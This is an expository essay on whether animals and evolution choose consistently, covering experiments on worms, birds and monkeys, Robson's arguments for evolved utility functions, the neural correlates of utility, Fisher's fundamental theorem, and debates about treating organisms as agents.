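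A third smell could also reverse the preference between two others. When the options were isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and a blank, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the blank, this ratio reversed, although only about 10% of worms went to trimethylthiazole. Diacetyl's share rose from about a third to more than half. This violates regularity, since adding an option made an existing one more popular.

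The circular choices arise partly from the worms' sense of smell. Trimethylthiazole normally attracted the worms but repelled them when diacetyl was in the background. Background trimethylthiazole didn't affect their attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor were attracted to trimethylthiazole with or without background diacetyl. One could therefore argue that trimethylthiazole is a different option when diacetyl is nearby. By the fitness standard discussed earlier, this would justify the circular choices only if the combination of smells were a sign of food or danger in the wild. Iwanir and colleagues didn't test this, and they note that the concentrations they used may not be typical of the worms' natural surroundings.

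The budget test could not detect any of these effects, because it always offered two foods. A worm can therefore have a consistent goal function for dividing its feeding between two streams, even if its preference between two smells depends on a third smell.

Mice have passed tests of consistent choice that include a third option. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev tested 15 mice in cages with four water dispensers (*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, 2017). In one experiment the rewards ranged from 6 to 22 microlitres of water, and in another the chance of a reward ranged from 20% to 80%. Each mouse made nearly 600 visits per session. The experimenters found no circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also found no detectable change in preference between the two best dispensers when the other two gave a poorer reward instead of nothing.

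However, the options in each experiment differed in only one way, and more water is better than less. Rivalan and colleagues point out that almost all reported violations involve options that differ in at least two ways. The mice were also judged consistent because no violation was statistically significant, and an experiment with 15 animals could miss a small effect.

Rufous hummingbirds gave a different result with flowers that varied in both the volume and the sweetness of their nectar. The birds chose between flowers with 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and flowers with 45 microlitres of 30% solution. When researchers added a third type, with 10 microlitres of 35% solution, the birds more strongly preferred the 45-microlitre flowers to the 15-microlitre ones.

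### Hunger, time and information

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* suggests that the third flower may have changed the hummingbirds' preferences by making them hungrier, which would give them more reason to favour the richest flower. The third flower yielded 59.5 joules per second, compared with 81.9 for the 15-microlitre flowers and 92.0 for the 45-microlitre ones, and the birds picked it about 20% of the time. If they divided their other choices evenly, their average yield would have fallen from about 87 to 81 joules per second.

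Hunger might also explain the result of an experiment on grey jays. Some of the jays had earlier collected about 62 raisins each and others about 25. When the jays could then choose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three further in, those that had collected fewer were more willing to go deeper.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the hunger explanation on starlings that chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. The birds also encountered one of two inferior third options, and their total food intake depended on which one it was. Six birds whose intake varied in this way tended to prefer the larger meal more strongly when the third option provided less food (p = 0.06). Six other birds received extra food to equalise their intake, and their preference did not change detectably (p = 0.68).

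Groups of six are too small for this contrast to be convincing on its own. A separate experiment with no third option provides stronger evidence. Changing how much extra food the birds received shifted their preference between the meals in the same direction (p = 0.008). Hunger can therefore produce an apparent inconsistency in starlings. Experimenters would have to repeat the hummingbird and jay studies with intake held equal to show that hunger had the same effect there, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every reported violation.

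The time needed to eat an option can matter too. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, gave 12 capuchins a choice between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece plus a piece of another food. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger offer in all four conditions. But when they liked the extra food much less than the favourite, eight of the 12 showed no clear preference with ten seconds between trials, and five showed no clear preference with 30 seconds. When they liked the extra food nearly as much as the favourite, one monkey showed no clear preference with ten seconds between trials, and all 12 showed a clear preference with 30 seconds.

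These monkeys appear to violate the assumption that more is better, which budget tests rely on. They nearly always ate the extra food when it was all they had, so they did find it edible. One explanation is that eating it delayed their next chance to get the favourite food, so it had a drawback as well as a benefit. Some monkeys may also have had a preference too slight to detect in about 60 choices per condition. Reporting only the group result would have hidden these individuals.

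Starlings can also choose consistently while giving up food. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave six starlings two options, each with a ten-second wait. One provided food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed at once whether food was coming. The other provided food 50% of the time but kept the bird uncertain until the end of the wait. The birds came to choose the 20% option 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food available, and still chose it when its chance of food fell to 10%. When they could choose between the lights directly, they usually took the one that signalled certain food over those that signalled an even chance, so they had not misunderstood the lights.

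A predator that could use such information to abandon hopeless chases would get one meal per 10 seconds of waiting from the informative option and one per 20 seconds from the other. If this explains the preference, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, the preference should disappear when the information comes too late to save time. In a second experiment, six other starlings learned the outcome only at the end of the wait, and they almost never chose the informative option.

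This calculation ignores the time a forager spends searching between opportunities. If we count the 25 seconds between trials in the first experiment as search time, a bird that could abandon hopeless waits would get a meal every 135 seconds from the informative option and every 70 seconds from the other. The informative option would be better only if searching took less than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the birds ignore search time when comparing the options because it is common to both. Their explanation therefore depends on how birds learn, as well as on the value of information in the wild.

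### From consistent choices to offspring

Katzen and colleagues distinguish consistent choice from *biological rationality*, which means choosing what serves inclusive fitness, and note that neither requires the other. To connect the two, experimenters must measure fitness as well as choice. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) tried to do this with females from ten inbred lines. They offered each male two females from different lines, covering all 45 pairs.

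There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten lines, and 95% of these sets contained no circle. Random outcomes would average 75% and would reach 95% only about three times in 10,000. The figure was again 95% when the experimenters repeated the test, 99% with males from an unrelated strain, and 100% in the dark. Each male chose only once, so this ranking describes the population. The similar results from two strains make it more likely that individual males shared the ranking, but don't show that any one male would follow it across all 45 pairs.

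The females also influenced the outcome, because some lines accepted males more readily than others. When Arbuthnott and colleagues corrected for this statistically, the share of sets without a circle fell to 88%, which was still higher than expected by chance. In a further test, males could approach two decapitated females, which could neither accept nor reject them. In four of five comparisons, the males tended to prefer the line that had been more popular when the females were alive.

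Arbuthnott and colleagues conclude that males tend to mate with the females that produce the most offspring. They report a significant correlation between preference and offspring number for every group of males, but only after removing one of the ten lines. Females from that line produced many offspring but attracted few males, which is the kind of evidence that would count against the conclusion. After the correction for female receptivity, the preferences were essentially uncorrelated with offspring number (r = 0.004). The evidence that these flies have a ranking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the ranking follows fitness.

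Even a ranking that followed fitness closely would not show that selection had made it consistent. In the worms that passed the budget test, learning affects how strongly they prefer one food. Newly hatched worms don't prefer either of the two foods, and Katzen and colleagues detected no effect of training in mutants with very little dopamine. Selection may have shaped the worms' ability to learn, but each worm's preferences also depended on what it had eaten.

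Training may also explain some of the monkeys' consistency. *Risky choice* suggests that its monkeys rarely reversed their preferences because they had extensive experience with the gambles. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues trained their animals for months and began collecting data only once their preferences seemed stable.

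## Behaving as if maximising and having a utility function

A worm that divides its feeding consistently between two foods behaves as if it had a utility function, but a fixed response to each situation could produce the same behaviour. Several economists have argued that selection would favour something closer to a real utility function, in which the animal combines inherited values with what it learns about its surroundings. If they are right, an observer who worked out those values could predict what the animal would choose from menus its ancestors never met.

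### Why not a list of responses?

One reason is that a utility function can take fewer resources to build than a list of responses. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares these two ways of choosing correctly between any two of N foods. The list needs a response for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, while the utility function needs only N values and some machinery for comparing them. If each response or value takes one unit of resources to build and the machinery takes 20, the two methods need the same total for eight foods. For 100 foods, the list needs 4,950 units and the utility function 120. The saving depends on the foods having one fixed ranking by fitness, so it is not available to the bird whose best choices among the thicket, the hedge and the field formed a circle.

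The main argument is that selection works over many generations, so it can shape responses only to conditions that last. Beetles may have been nutritious for a million years, but a log full of them this week may be empty next month. Past selection has in effect tested how valuable beetles are as food, but only the individual animal can find out where they are now.

A simple case of Robson and Robalino's foraging model shows what a bird gains by combining an inherited utility function with its own observations. In this case, the bird produces young at a rate of √b + √r, where b and r are the quantities of beetles and berries it eats in a day. The square roots make a mixed diet worthwhile. If a whole day's search would yield p units of beetles or q units of berries, the bird should spend a share p/(p + q) of the day on beetles. That share is two-thirds in a year when p is 6 and q is 3, and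 a quarter in a year when p is 2 and q is 6. A bird that always spent two-thirds of its time on beetles would have 9% fewer young in the second year than if it had spent a quarter. A bird that inherited the square-root function and observed p and q for itself would choose the best share in both years.

Economists often describe this arrangement as a contract in which evolution, like the owner of a firm, sets the incentives and the individual, like a manager, handles daily business. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain that the description isn't literal. Individuals inherit different utility functions, and the functions that lead to more offspring become more common.

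The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a list of responses can be turned into a utility function by the same trick that made a twitching creature a utility maximiser. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) describes an individual with such a function as an automaton. The informational argument therefore needs a narrower idea of a utility function, in which the values stay the same while the individual's information about local conditions changes. Rayo and Robson think this describes people better than the automaton does, although they call their reason speculative and accept that some human values change with conditions, as when a cold drink is pleasant only because we are warm.

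### Robson's bandit result

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, states the informational argument mathematically, using a *two-armed bandit*, a problem named after a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player doesn't know. A bird choosing between two unfamiliar feeding patches faces this problem. Each visit yields some amount of food, and each amount leads to an expected number of offspring.

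Robson shows that if the bird scores each meal by the expected number of offspring from eating it, and makes many visits, a simple rule of thumb achieves the highest possible expected number of offspring. The rule doesn't require the bird to have beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that achieves this maximum for all distributions of food must produce choices that reveal exactly these scores as the bird's utility function.

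The animal whose number of offspring is the square root of its food shows why the converse holds. For this animal, an even chance of 9 units or 1 is worth the same as 4 units for certain. If one patch offers that gamble and the other a steady yield, an optimal rule must choose the gamble when the steady yield is below 4 units and the steady patch when it is above. If a rule chooses optimally from every such pair of patches, its choices determine the whole function from food to offspring, up to scale and zero point.

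The argument depends on the phrase "for all distributions". If every patch the bird's ancestors met had a steady yield, going where there was more food would have been optimal, and any utility function that increased with food would fit that rule. If every patch yielded either one standard meal or nothing, the bird would only have to count its successes. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two success-or-failure options. They gave up some food early on to learn which was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. This is good evidence that the birds learn efficiently, but a bird with almost any utility function for food would do the same.

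No population has met every possible distribution, and mutation and drift shape its responses to those it hasn't met. But a varied history can narrow the range of likely responses. If ancestors often had to choose between the 9-or-1 patch and a steady yield, sometimes of 3.5 and sometimes of 4.5, they would have evolved a switching point somewhere between those two amounts. The result suggests that animals from highly variable environments should behave more nearly as if they had the utility function that Robson describes. It doesn't show that selection produces the function exactly. Nor does it show that a brain calculates or stores the function, which is only implicit in the choices.

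### Why value food and sex instead of offspring?

Offspring are what selection ultimately counts, so it may seem odd that animals value food and sex at all. One answer is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options:

| Option | Chance of one offspring | Chance of two offspring | Expected offspring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
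| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

An individual that cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with the same probability. The individual therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and mistakenly commits to B with probability 1/3, whereas an individual with a built-in taste for A always chooses A.

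After the trials, the experimenter averages 14/9 offspring and the individual with the taste averages 15/9. If these rates persist and the risks are independent, a lineage with the taste that starts at the same size as an experimenting lineage will be about twice as large after ten generations. More trials improve the experimenter's choice only slowly. An individual that tried each option five times would still commit to B about 14% of the time, and few animals breed often enough to make that many trials.

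This advantage disappears if the better option changes too often. If A and B are equally likely to be better in any generation, a fixed taste for A is right only half the time, while the experimenter is still right two-thirds of the time. Selection should therefore favour innate values for things whose worth is stable, such as sugar, and learned values for the rest. Price and Jones argue that an individual's fitness is not settled until after its death, so animals need nearer goals that give them feedback while they can still act on it.

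Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue. It could not calculate every game to its end, so it scored positions by features such as the pieces left on the board, much as an animal might score a day by the food it found. An inherited taste draws on the lives of many ancestors, just as a good scoring system for chess draws on many complete games.

### Values that make up for mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, take a different view of what those values should be. They show that an individual who perfectly understood how the world works would do best by caring only about descendants. Valuing food and sex is useful because individuals misjudge the consequences of eating and mating. These values should therefore correct for the misjudgements, and need not measure how much food or sex contributes to fitness.

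In their model, an individual decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal. Let δ be its own estimate of how much accepting would raise its chance of reproducing, and let Δ be the true figure. Reproducing has a utility of 1 and accepting carries a bonus of y, so the individual accepts when δ + y is above zero. The best bonus satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

In words, when the individual is undecided, accepting should on average make no difference to its chance of reproducing.

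For example, suppose the true effect averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If the bird's estimate δ is −0.1, it expects the meal to do slight harm, but on average the meal will raise its chance of reproducing by 0.05. The true effect averages zero when δ is −0.2, so the best bonus is 0.2. This holds even if most meals look very good to the bird and it overestimates their value on average, because only errors near the point of indecision affect what it does. When δ is 0.6, for instance, the true effect averages only 0.4, but the bird would accept the meal anyway.

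An observer who worked out this bird's bonus for eating would therefore learn about the bird's errors as well as about food. If the bird judged some other action correctly, the best bonus for that action would be zero, however important the action was for reproduction.

The same reasoning can make values depend on the menu. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people may have good information about the dangers of this season's hunting but poor information about next year's famine. It could then be useful for people to find a steak within reach hard to refuse, but to rely more on their own judgement about whether to hunt for one. A single value for steak cannot do both. Samuelson and Swinkels solve this by letting an uneaten steak in plain view lower a person's utility. They suggest that this is why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. So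 even a utility function that selection had shaped for good decisions might give the same option different values on different menus.

### Rules of thumb in new environments

Many evolutionary psychologists doubt that maximising is the right description. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, write that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They argue that selection can only preserve mechanisms that worked well for ancestors, and cannot fit an individual's behaviour to its particular situation.

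Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, applies this to taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, so a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, and people still like it although extra calories now often harm them. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if human taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to like lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers.

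These examples count against the claim that fitness is the goal function, but not against utility functions, because a person who always preferred the sweeter food could satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The informational argument even predicts such cases. According to Robson and Samuelson, selection has had no time to attach utility to a drive-through breakfast, but it can attach utility to the relief from hunger it brings. Where relief from hunger no longer goes with good nutrition, an animal with this utility function will eat badly.

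A rule of thumb can also fail by producing choices that fit no ranking. Suppose the berries in a wood come in three shades of red, scored 2, 4 and 6, and three sizes, scored 1, 2 and 3. A berry's energy is its size plus three times its redness. One bird judges energy by taste and takes the berry with the most. A second bird takes the reddest berry, choosing the largest if several look equally red. The second bird cannot distinguish shades one point apart, but the shades of wild berries differ by at least two points.

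The nine kinds of berry can form 502 menus of two or more, and the two birds choose the same berry from each. A gardener then introduces a berry with a redness of 5.

| Berry | Redness | Size | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large wild | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Medium garden | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Small wild | 6 | 1 | 19 |

The energy-maximising bird ranks the small wild berry first, the garden berry second and the large wild berry last. The other bird takes the large wild berry over the garden berry, and the garden berry over the small wild one, because the berries in each pair look equally red to it and it prefers the larger. But it can see that the small wild berry is redder than the large wild one, so it takes the small one. Adding a single berry has revealed that its choices form a circle.

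While there were only wild berries, selection on the birds' choices could not have favoured either bird, though the rule follower would have been fitter if tasting took longer than looking. The energy maximiser would not always do better with new foods either. If the gardener bred a pale berry that tasted rich but contained no energy, the energy maximiser would take it, while the rule follower would ignore it as long as redder berries were available.

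### Utility as activity in the brain

Looking inside their brains might distinguish two birds that choose alike in every ancestral situation. Robson and Robalino describe three kinds of utility that Robson and Samuelson distinguished in 2024. *Representational utility* only describes choices, as in revealed preference theory. *Substantive utility* is measurable neural activity that drives choices. *Hedonic utility* is substantive utility that an individual also feels as pleasure. Robson and Samuelson argue that utility is substantive but are more tentative about whether it is hedonic.

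Their main evidence is a 2014 experiment on two monkeys by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz. The researchers first plotted a utility function for each monkey from its choices between gambles and certain amounts of juice. The functions were S-shaped and predicted choices between other gambles and certain amounts. The researchers then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation. The neurons' firing rates rose with the amount of juice much as the utilities did.

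The match is striking because the researchers calculated the utilities from behaviour alone. But it comes from two animals, and it doesn't show that the firing causes the choices. Scientists also disagree about what dopamine does. Schultz emphasises its role in learning, while the neuroscientist Kent Berridge holds that it reflects wanting something.

Even a signal that did drive choice need not obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose that, in the earlier common ratio test, a monkey's neurons fire in proportion to the amount of juice multiplied by a weight for its probability, and the monkey always takes the option with the stronger signal. The weights are 1 for certainty, 0.7 for an 80% chance, 0.3 for a 25% chance and 0.26 for a 20% chance. The monkey chooses 0.3 ml for certain over an 80% chance of 0.4 ml, because 0.30 is more than 0.28. But it chooses a 20% chance of 0.4 ml over a 25%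 chance of 0.3 ml, because 0.104 is more than 0.090. These choices violate independence, even though the monkey's brain computes a value for each option and the monkey chooses the option with the highest value.

A neural signal may not assign each reward a fixed value either. In a 1999 experiment that Robson describes, Léon Tremblay and Schultz recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, while monkeys saw rewards in pairs. If a monkey preferred A to B and B to C, many neurons responded strongly to B when the alternative was C and weakly when it was A. Their activity depended on which of the two rewards the monkey preferred. A monkey with circular preferences could have neurons like this too, because it would still prefer one reward in each pair.

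Robson sees an advantage in relative signals. Neurons are noisy and can distinguish only a limited number of levels. If an animal can tell only whether an option is above or below one threshold, and guesses when two options fall on the same side, it makes the fewest mistakes when the threshold is at the median of the options it usually meets. It then picks the worse of two options 25% of the time. With nine thresholds spaced so that options are equally likely to fall in each interval, it does so 5% of the time. The thresholds should therefore move when conditions change, and the same beetle should produce a stronger signal in a poor season than in a rich one. Such a scale helps the animal find the larger of two meals, but its shape depends on how common each size of meal is, so choosing the gamble with the highest average signal may not maximise expected offspring.

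There is also some doubt about which neural quantity should count as utility. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, examines a dispute over whether neural values belong to goods or to the actions that obtain them, and questions the common view that the evidence favours goods. Robson and Samuelson's 2011 model separates *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, which follows it. They cite a study in which people expected to be happier in California, although Californians were no happier than anyone else. In the model, selection favours this mismatch. Shifting the steep part of the utility scale after a choice helps the individual make its next choice, but anticipating the shift would distort the first one. The dopamine neurons in the juice experiment responded to juice the monkeys had just received, so their firing may be closer to experienced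 utility than to decision utility.

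## Comparing evolution with an optimising agent

Biologists and AI researchers use the language of goals for evolution and genes as well as for animals. They may write that evolution chose one type over another, that an organism pursues its own spread, that a gene does so, or that evolution designed people to have children but got people who use contraception. These four comparisons depend on different facts.

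| Comparison | What would have to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution chooses among inherited types | The types that displace others rank higher in one fixed ordering |
| An organism pursues its own fitness | Its traits work together to raise its fitness as far as its options allow |
| A gene pursues its own spread | The versions that become common are the ones that best promote their own copying |
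| Evolution designs agents with goals of their own | Organisms have goals that guide them in new conditions, and these goals differ from fitness |

### Evolution as a chooser among types

Evolution sometimes behaves like a consistent chooser. Suppose three asexual types of bird raise an average of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 young per bird, whatever the other types do. In any mixture, the type that raises the most young takes over. If we treat each takeover as a choice, the choices fit a single ranking of the types. The population's average fitness also rises until only the fittest type is left.

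*Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) describes a similar result for sexual populations. Average fitness rises reliably if a single gene affects survival, individuals mate at random, and no type's fitness depends on how common it is. Many biologists have assumed that something like this holds in general, often because of a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

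Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that average fitness never falls. George Price (1972) argued that Fisher had meant something narrower. He divided the change in average fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment, and took the theorem to describe only the first. Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, give the version for separate generations:

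partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness.

The *additive genetic variance* is the part of the variation in fitness that we can predict by adding up the average effects of an individual's genes. The partial change is how much mean fitness would change if the genes' frequencies changed but their average effects stayed the same.

The difference matters when types affect one another. Suppose half the birds in an asexual population share food and half steal it. A sharer raises one young plus the proportion of sharers in the population, and a thief raises 0.2 more. Sharers therefore raise 1.5 young and thieves 1.7, for a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.01. In the next generation, 53.1% of the birds are thieves. If each type still raised as many young as before, the mean would rise by 0.01/1.6, or 0.00625, in line with the theorem. But there are now fewer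 sharers, so both types raise fewer young and the mean falls to 1.575. Thieves continue to spread until they are the only type left and each bird raises 1.2 young, although birds in a population of only sharers would raise 2 each.

Fisher counted such losses as a deterioration of the environment, which for him included changes in gene frequencies. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, find this division useful and apply it to a puzzle about clutch size. In many bird populations, larger clutches seem to have higher fitness and clutch size is partly inherited, yet clutches don't get larger. One explanation, from a model by Cooke and colleagues, is that birds compete for territory. Suppose birds lay five eggs per hectare and hold one hectare on average. A bird that is 10% more aggressive than average holds 1.1 hectares and lays 5.5 eggs. If selection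 makes the next generation 2% more aggressive, clutches would average 5.1 eggs if competition stayed the same. But all the birds now fight harder over the same land, so the average territory is still one hectare and the average clutch is still five eggs.

Selection in this population favours larger clutches, but it would be wrong to predict from this that clutches will grow. Frank and Slatkin conclude that we cannot predict evolution from the fitness gradient alone, because we also need to know how the population changes its own conditions.

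Birch objects to calling Fisher's partial change the effect of natural selection. When thieves spread, selection also causes the loss from having fewer sharers. In 2008, Okasha suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that when genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection cannot act without changing the environment in Fisher's sense. In those cases, the theorem correctly gives one part of the total change in mean fitness, but doesn't guarantee that the total is positive or that evolution stops at a maximum.

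### Moran's result

Mean fitness can fall even if every genotype's fitness is fixed. Patrick Moran proved this in 1964 for two genes that jointly affect fitness. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin 1973) lists Moran's three findings: mean fitness doesn't depend only on how common each version of each gene is, a population can come to rest where mean fitness is not at a peak or any other stationary value, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

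To see how fitness can fall, suppose birds carry two copies of each of two genes on different chromosomes. One gene has versions A and a, and the other has B and b. A bird with two different versions of each gene (AaBb) has a fitness of 1. A bird with two identical copies of each gene has a fitness of 0.8, and a bird with two different versions of only one gene has a fitness of 0.6.

If half the eggs and sperm in a population initially carry AB and half carry ab, half the young are AaBb and the rest are AABB or aabb, so mean fitness is 0.9. But when AaBb birds breed, half of their eggs and sperm carry the new combinations Ab and aB. Some of the next generation are therefore mixed for only one gene, and mean fitness falls to 0.780. It then keeps falling until it settles at 0.75.

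Every version of each gene has a frequency of 50% throughout, so we can't work out from gene frequencies whether mean fitness is 0.9 or 0.75. Fisher's theorem still holds. Birds with A do exactly as well on average as birds with a, and the same is true of B and b, so the additive variance is zero and, under the theorem, none of the change counts as an effect of selection. But selection does make the first fall slightly larger. If all the birds had bred equally well, mean fitness in the second generation would have been 0.788 instead of 0.780. The fittest birds have combinations that break up when they breed, so their greater success produces more of the bad combinations.

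### Types that displace one another in a cycle

Evolution can also fail to choose consistently in the most basic sense, because the types that win may not fit any ordering. The best-known example is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States. The New York Times (2026) describes three kinds of male, which differ in throat colour and behaviour. Orange males guard up to six females each and take females from blue males. Blue males guard one or two females and usually chase yellow males away. Yellow males have no territory, but mate secretly with females that orange males can't guard because they have too many. Barry Sinervo noticed that orange males were most common for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again. He and Curtis Lively modelled the competition as a game of rock-paper-scissors in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*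 (1996).

With some simplified numbers, suppose that each colour is an inherited type and that a male's fitness is

1 + ½ × (share of males he beats − share of males who beat him).

In a population of blue males, a rare orange male has a fitness of about 1.5, so orange spreads. Yellow likewise spreads among orange males, and blue spreads among yellow males. An observer who took these results as evolution's choices would conclude that it prefers orange to blue, yellow to orange and blue to yellow.

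If all three colours compete, starting with 60% orange, 20% yellow and 20% blue, the initial fitnesses are 1 for orange, 1.2 for yellow and 0.8 for blue, with a mean of 1. After five generations, 51% of the males are yellow and 39% are orange. Fitter types keep replacing less fit ones, but mean fitness in this model is always 1, because every gain for one male is a loss for another. In the first generation, Fisher's selection term is 0.016, and the change in the competition cancels it exactly.

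We could restore an ordering by treating "orange among blue males" and "orange among yellow males" as different options, just as we distinguished a thicket with a field to fall back on from one without. But we would then be ordering situations, and that ordering would not show which of the three colours evolution favours.

The real lizards are more complicated than this model. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that orange and blue males differ in the DNA that regulates one gene, but that yellow males seem to develop from the same genetic background as blue ones. Selection therefore acts on two inherited types, one of which can develop into either a blue or a yellow male. The cycle in mating success remains, and their simulations suggest that this arrangement preserves the variety better than three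 inherited types would. The two types are still hard to rank, because the orange variant should do well when most other males are blue and badly when most are yellow.

### The organism as an agent

Evolved organisms might be consistent choosers even if evolution is not. A thief in the food-sharing population does the best it can given what the others do, although the population would be better off without thieves. Birch therefore separates claims about a population's average fitness from the claim that, at a stable equilibrium, each individual has the fittest of the traits available to it. Behavioural ecologists usually rely on the second kind of claim.

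Inheritance can prevent this too. Suppose that in a region with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have a fitness of 1 because it protects them, people without it have 0.9, and people with two copies have 0.2 because they develop sickle-cell disease. The population stops changing when one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell variant, because both versions then have the same average success. Only about 20% of people have the fittest combination, one copy of each version. About 79% lack protection and 1% have the disease, because parents with the fittest combination cannot pass it to all their children.

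The biologist Alan Grafen tried to connect selection with a maximising agent more formally. His *Formal Darwinism* project compares equations for gene frequencies with an *optimisation programme*, which specifies the strategies open to an individual and the quantity it is supposed to maximise. He uses two conditions. There is no *scope for selection* if selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency. There is no *potential for positive selection* if no available strategy would spread when a mutant introduced it. Grafen proved four links:

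- If every individual uses its best strategy, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene changes in frequency according to how strongly carrying it goes with doing well.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual uses its best strategy.

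The sickle-cell example shows that we can learn little from these links about where evolution stops. The gene frequencies no longer change, so there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection because a mutation that gave everyone the protection without the disease would spread. The links correctly imply that some people lack the best trait, but not that the mutation will ever appear or that the population will leave its present equilibrium. Birch concludes that Grafen's results, like Fisher's theorem, do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation.

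He sees more promise in showing that particular traits evolved in conditions that favour an optimum. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium could be a temporary stop. It would end if a mutation put both versions of the gene on one chromosome, because parents could then pass on the protective combination intact. A population reaches its final stop only if such mutations arise before the environment changes. For a choice such as clutch size, a biologist would therefore need evidence about how long the birds' conditions had lasted and how readily the trait could evolve.

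Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that we can sensibly treat an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. Organisms usually come close to this because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. An ant infected with a liver fluke is an exception. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant still forages in ways that keep it alive, so an observer who assumed that both behaviours served a single goal would misunderstand it.

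Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, replies that a strict version of this condition would exclude nearly every organism, since most have some traits that evolved for other reasons. But if unity comes in degrees, it is unclear how much an organism needs. When studying choice, it may be enough to apply the condition to the behaviour in question. The fluke makes the ant's position on the grass useless as evidence of what the ant's genes favour, but it need not affect what we can learn from the ant's choice of food.

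### Gardner's defence and Schulz's limits

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that Okasha focuses too much on whether organisms fit the description of an agent. Biologists treat them as agents because this helps them make predictions. To calculate the best value of a trait, they must specify whose goal the trait serves and what that goal is, but they needn't assume that any real organism has reached that value.

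The earlier clutch-size function, W, illustrates this. It peaks at five eggs, but if a richer food supply raises each chick's chance of survival in a clutch of n from 1 − n/10 to 1 − n/12, the best clutch is six. A biologist can predict that birds in richer places will lay more eggs, and test this by comparing populations, even if all the birds lay slightly fewer than the best number.

In Gardner's view, Fisher's theorem is useful in the same way. It shows that the individual is the agent and fitness is the goal, or inclusive fitness if relatives interact, without implying that adaptation is perfect. This answers the complaint that real organisms are rarely optimal, but it doesn't fully answer Birch's objection that the theorem's partial change isn't the whole effect of selection. The theorem also doesn't supply a goal that works for every social interaction, as the island models showed.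 Gardner's case is strongest when the predictions succeed, which supports the model for the trait in question.

In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) accepts that fitness and utility will often rank options in the same order, but doubts that fitness plays the same role in evolutionary theory as utility does in economic theory. Selection improves a trait through small changes and can stop at a local peak, whereas the agent in economic theory compares all its options and takes the best.

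His main objection is that values from different utility functions can't be compared. Prairie dogs dig tunnels that protect them from extremes of temperature. If a prairie dog would leave 2.0 young without tunnels and 2.4 with them, tunnels raise its fitness by 0.4, because both figures count young. A person who can't afford a house by the sea might come to prefer living inland. Her utility for living inland might be 0.4 before the change and 0.9 after it, but these figures don't show that she is better off, because they come from different utility functions, each with its own arbitrary scale.

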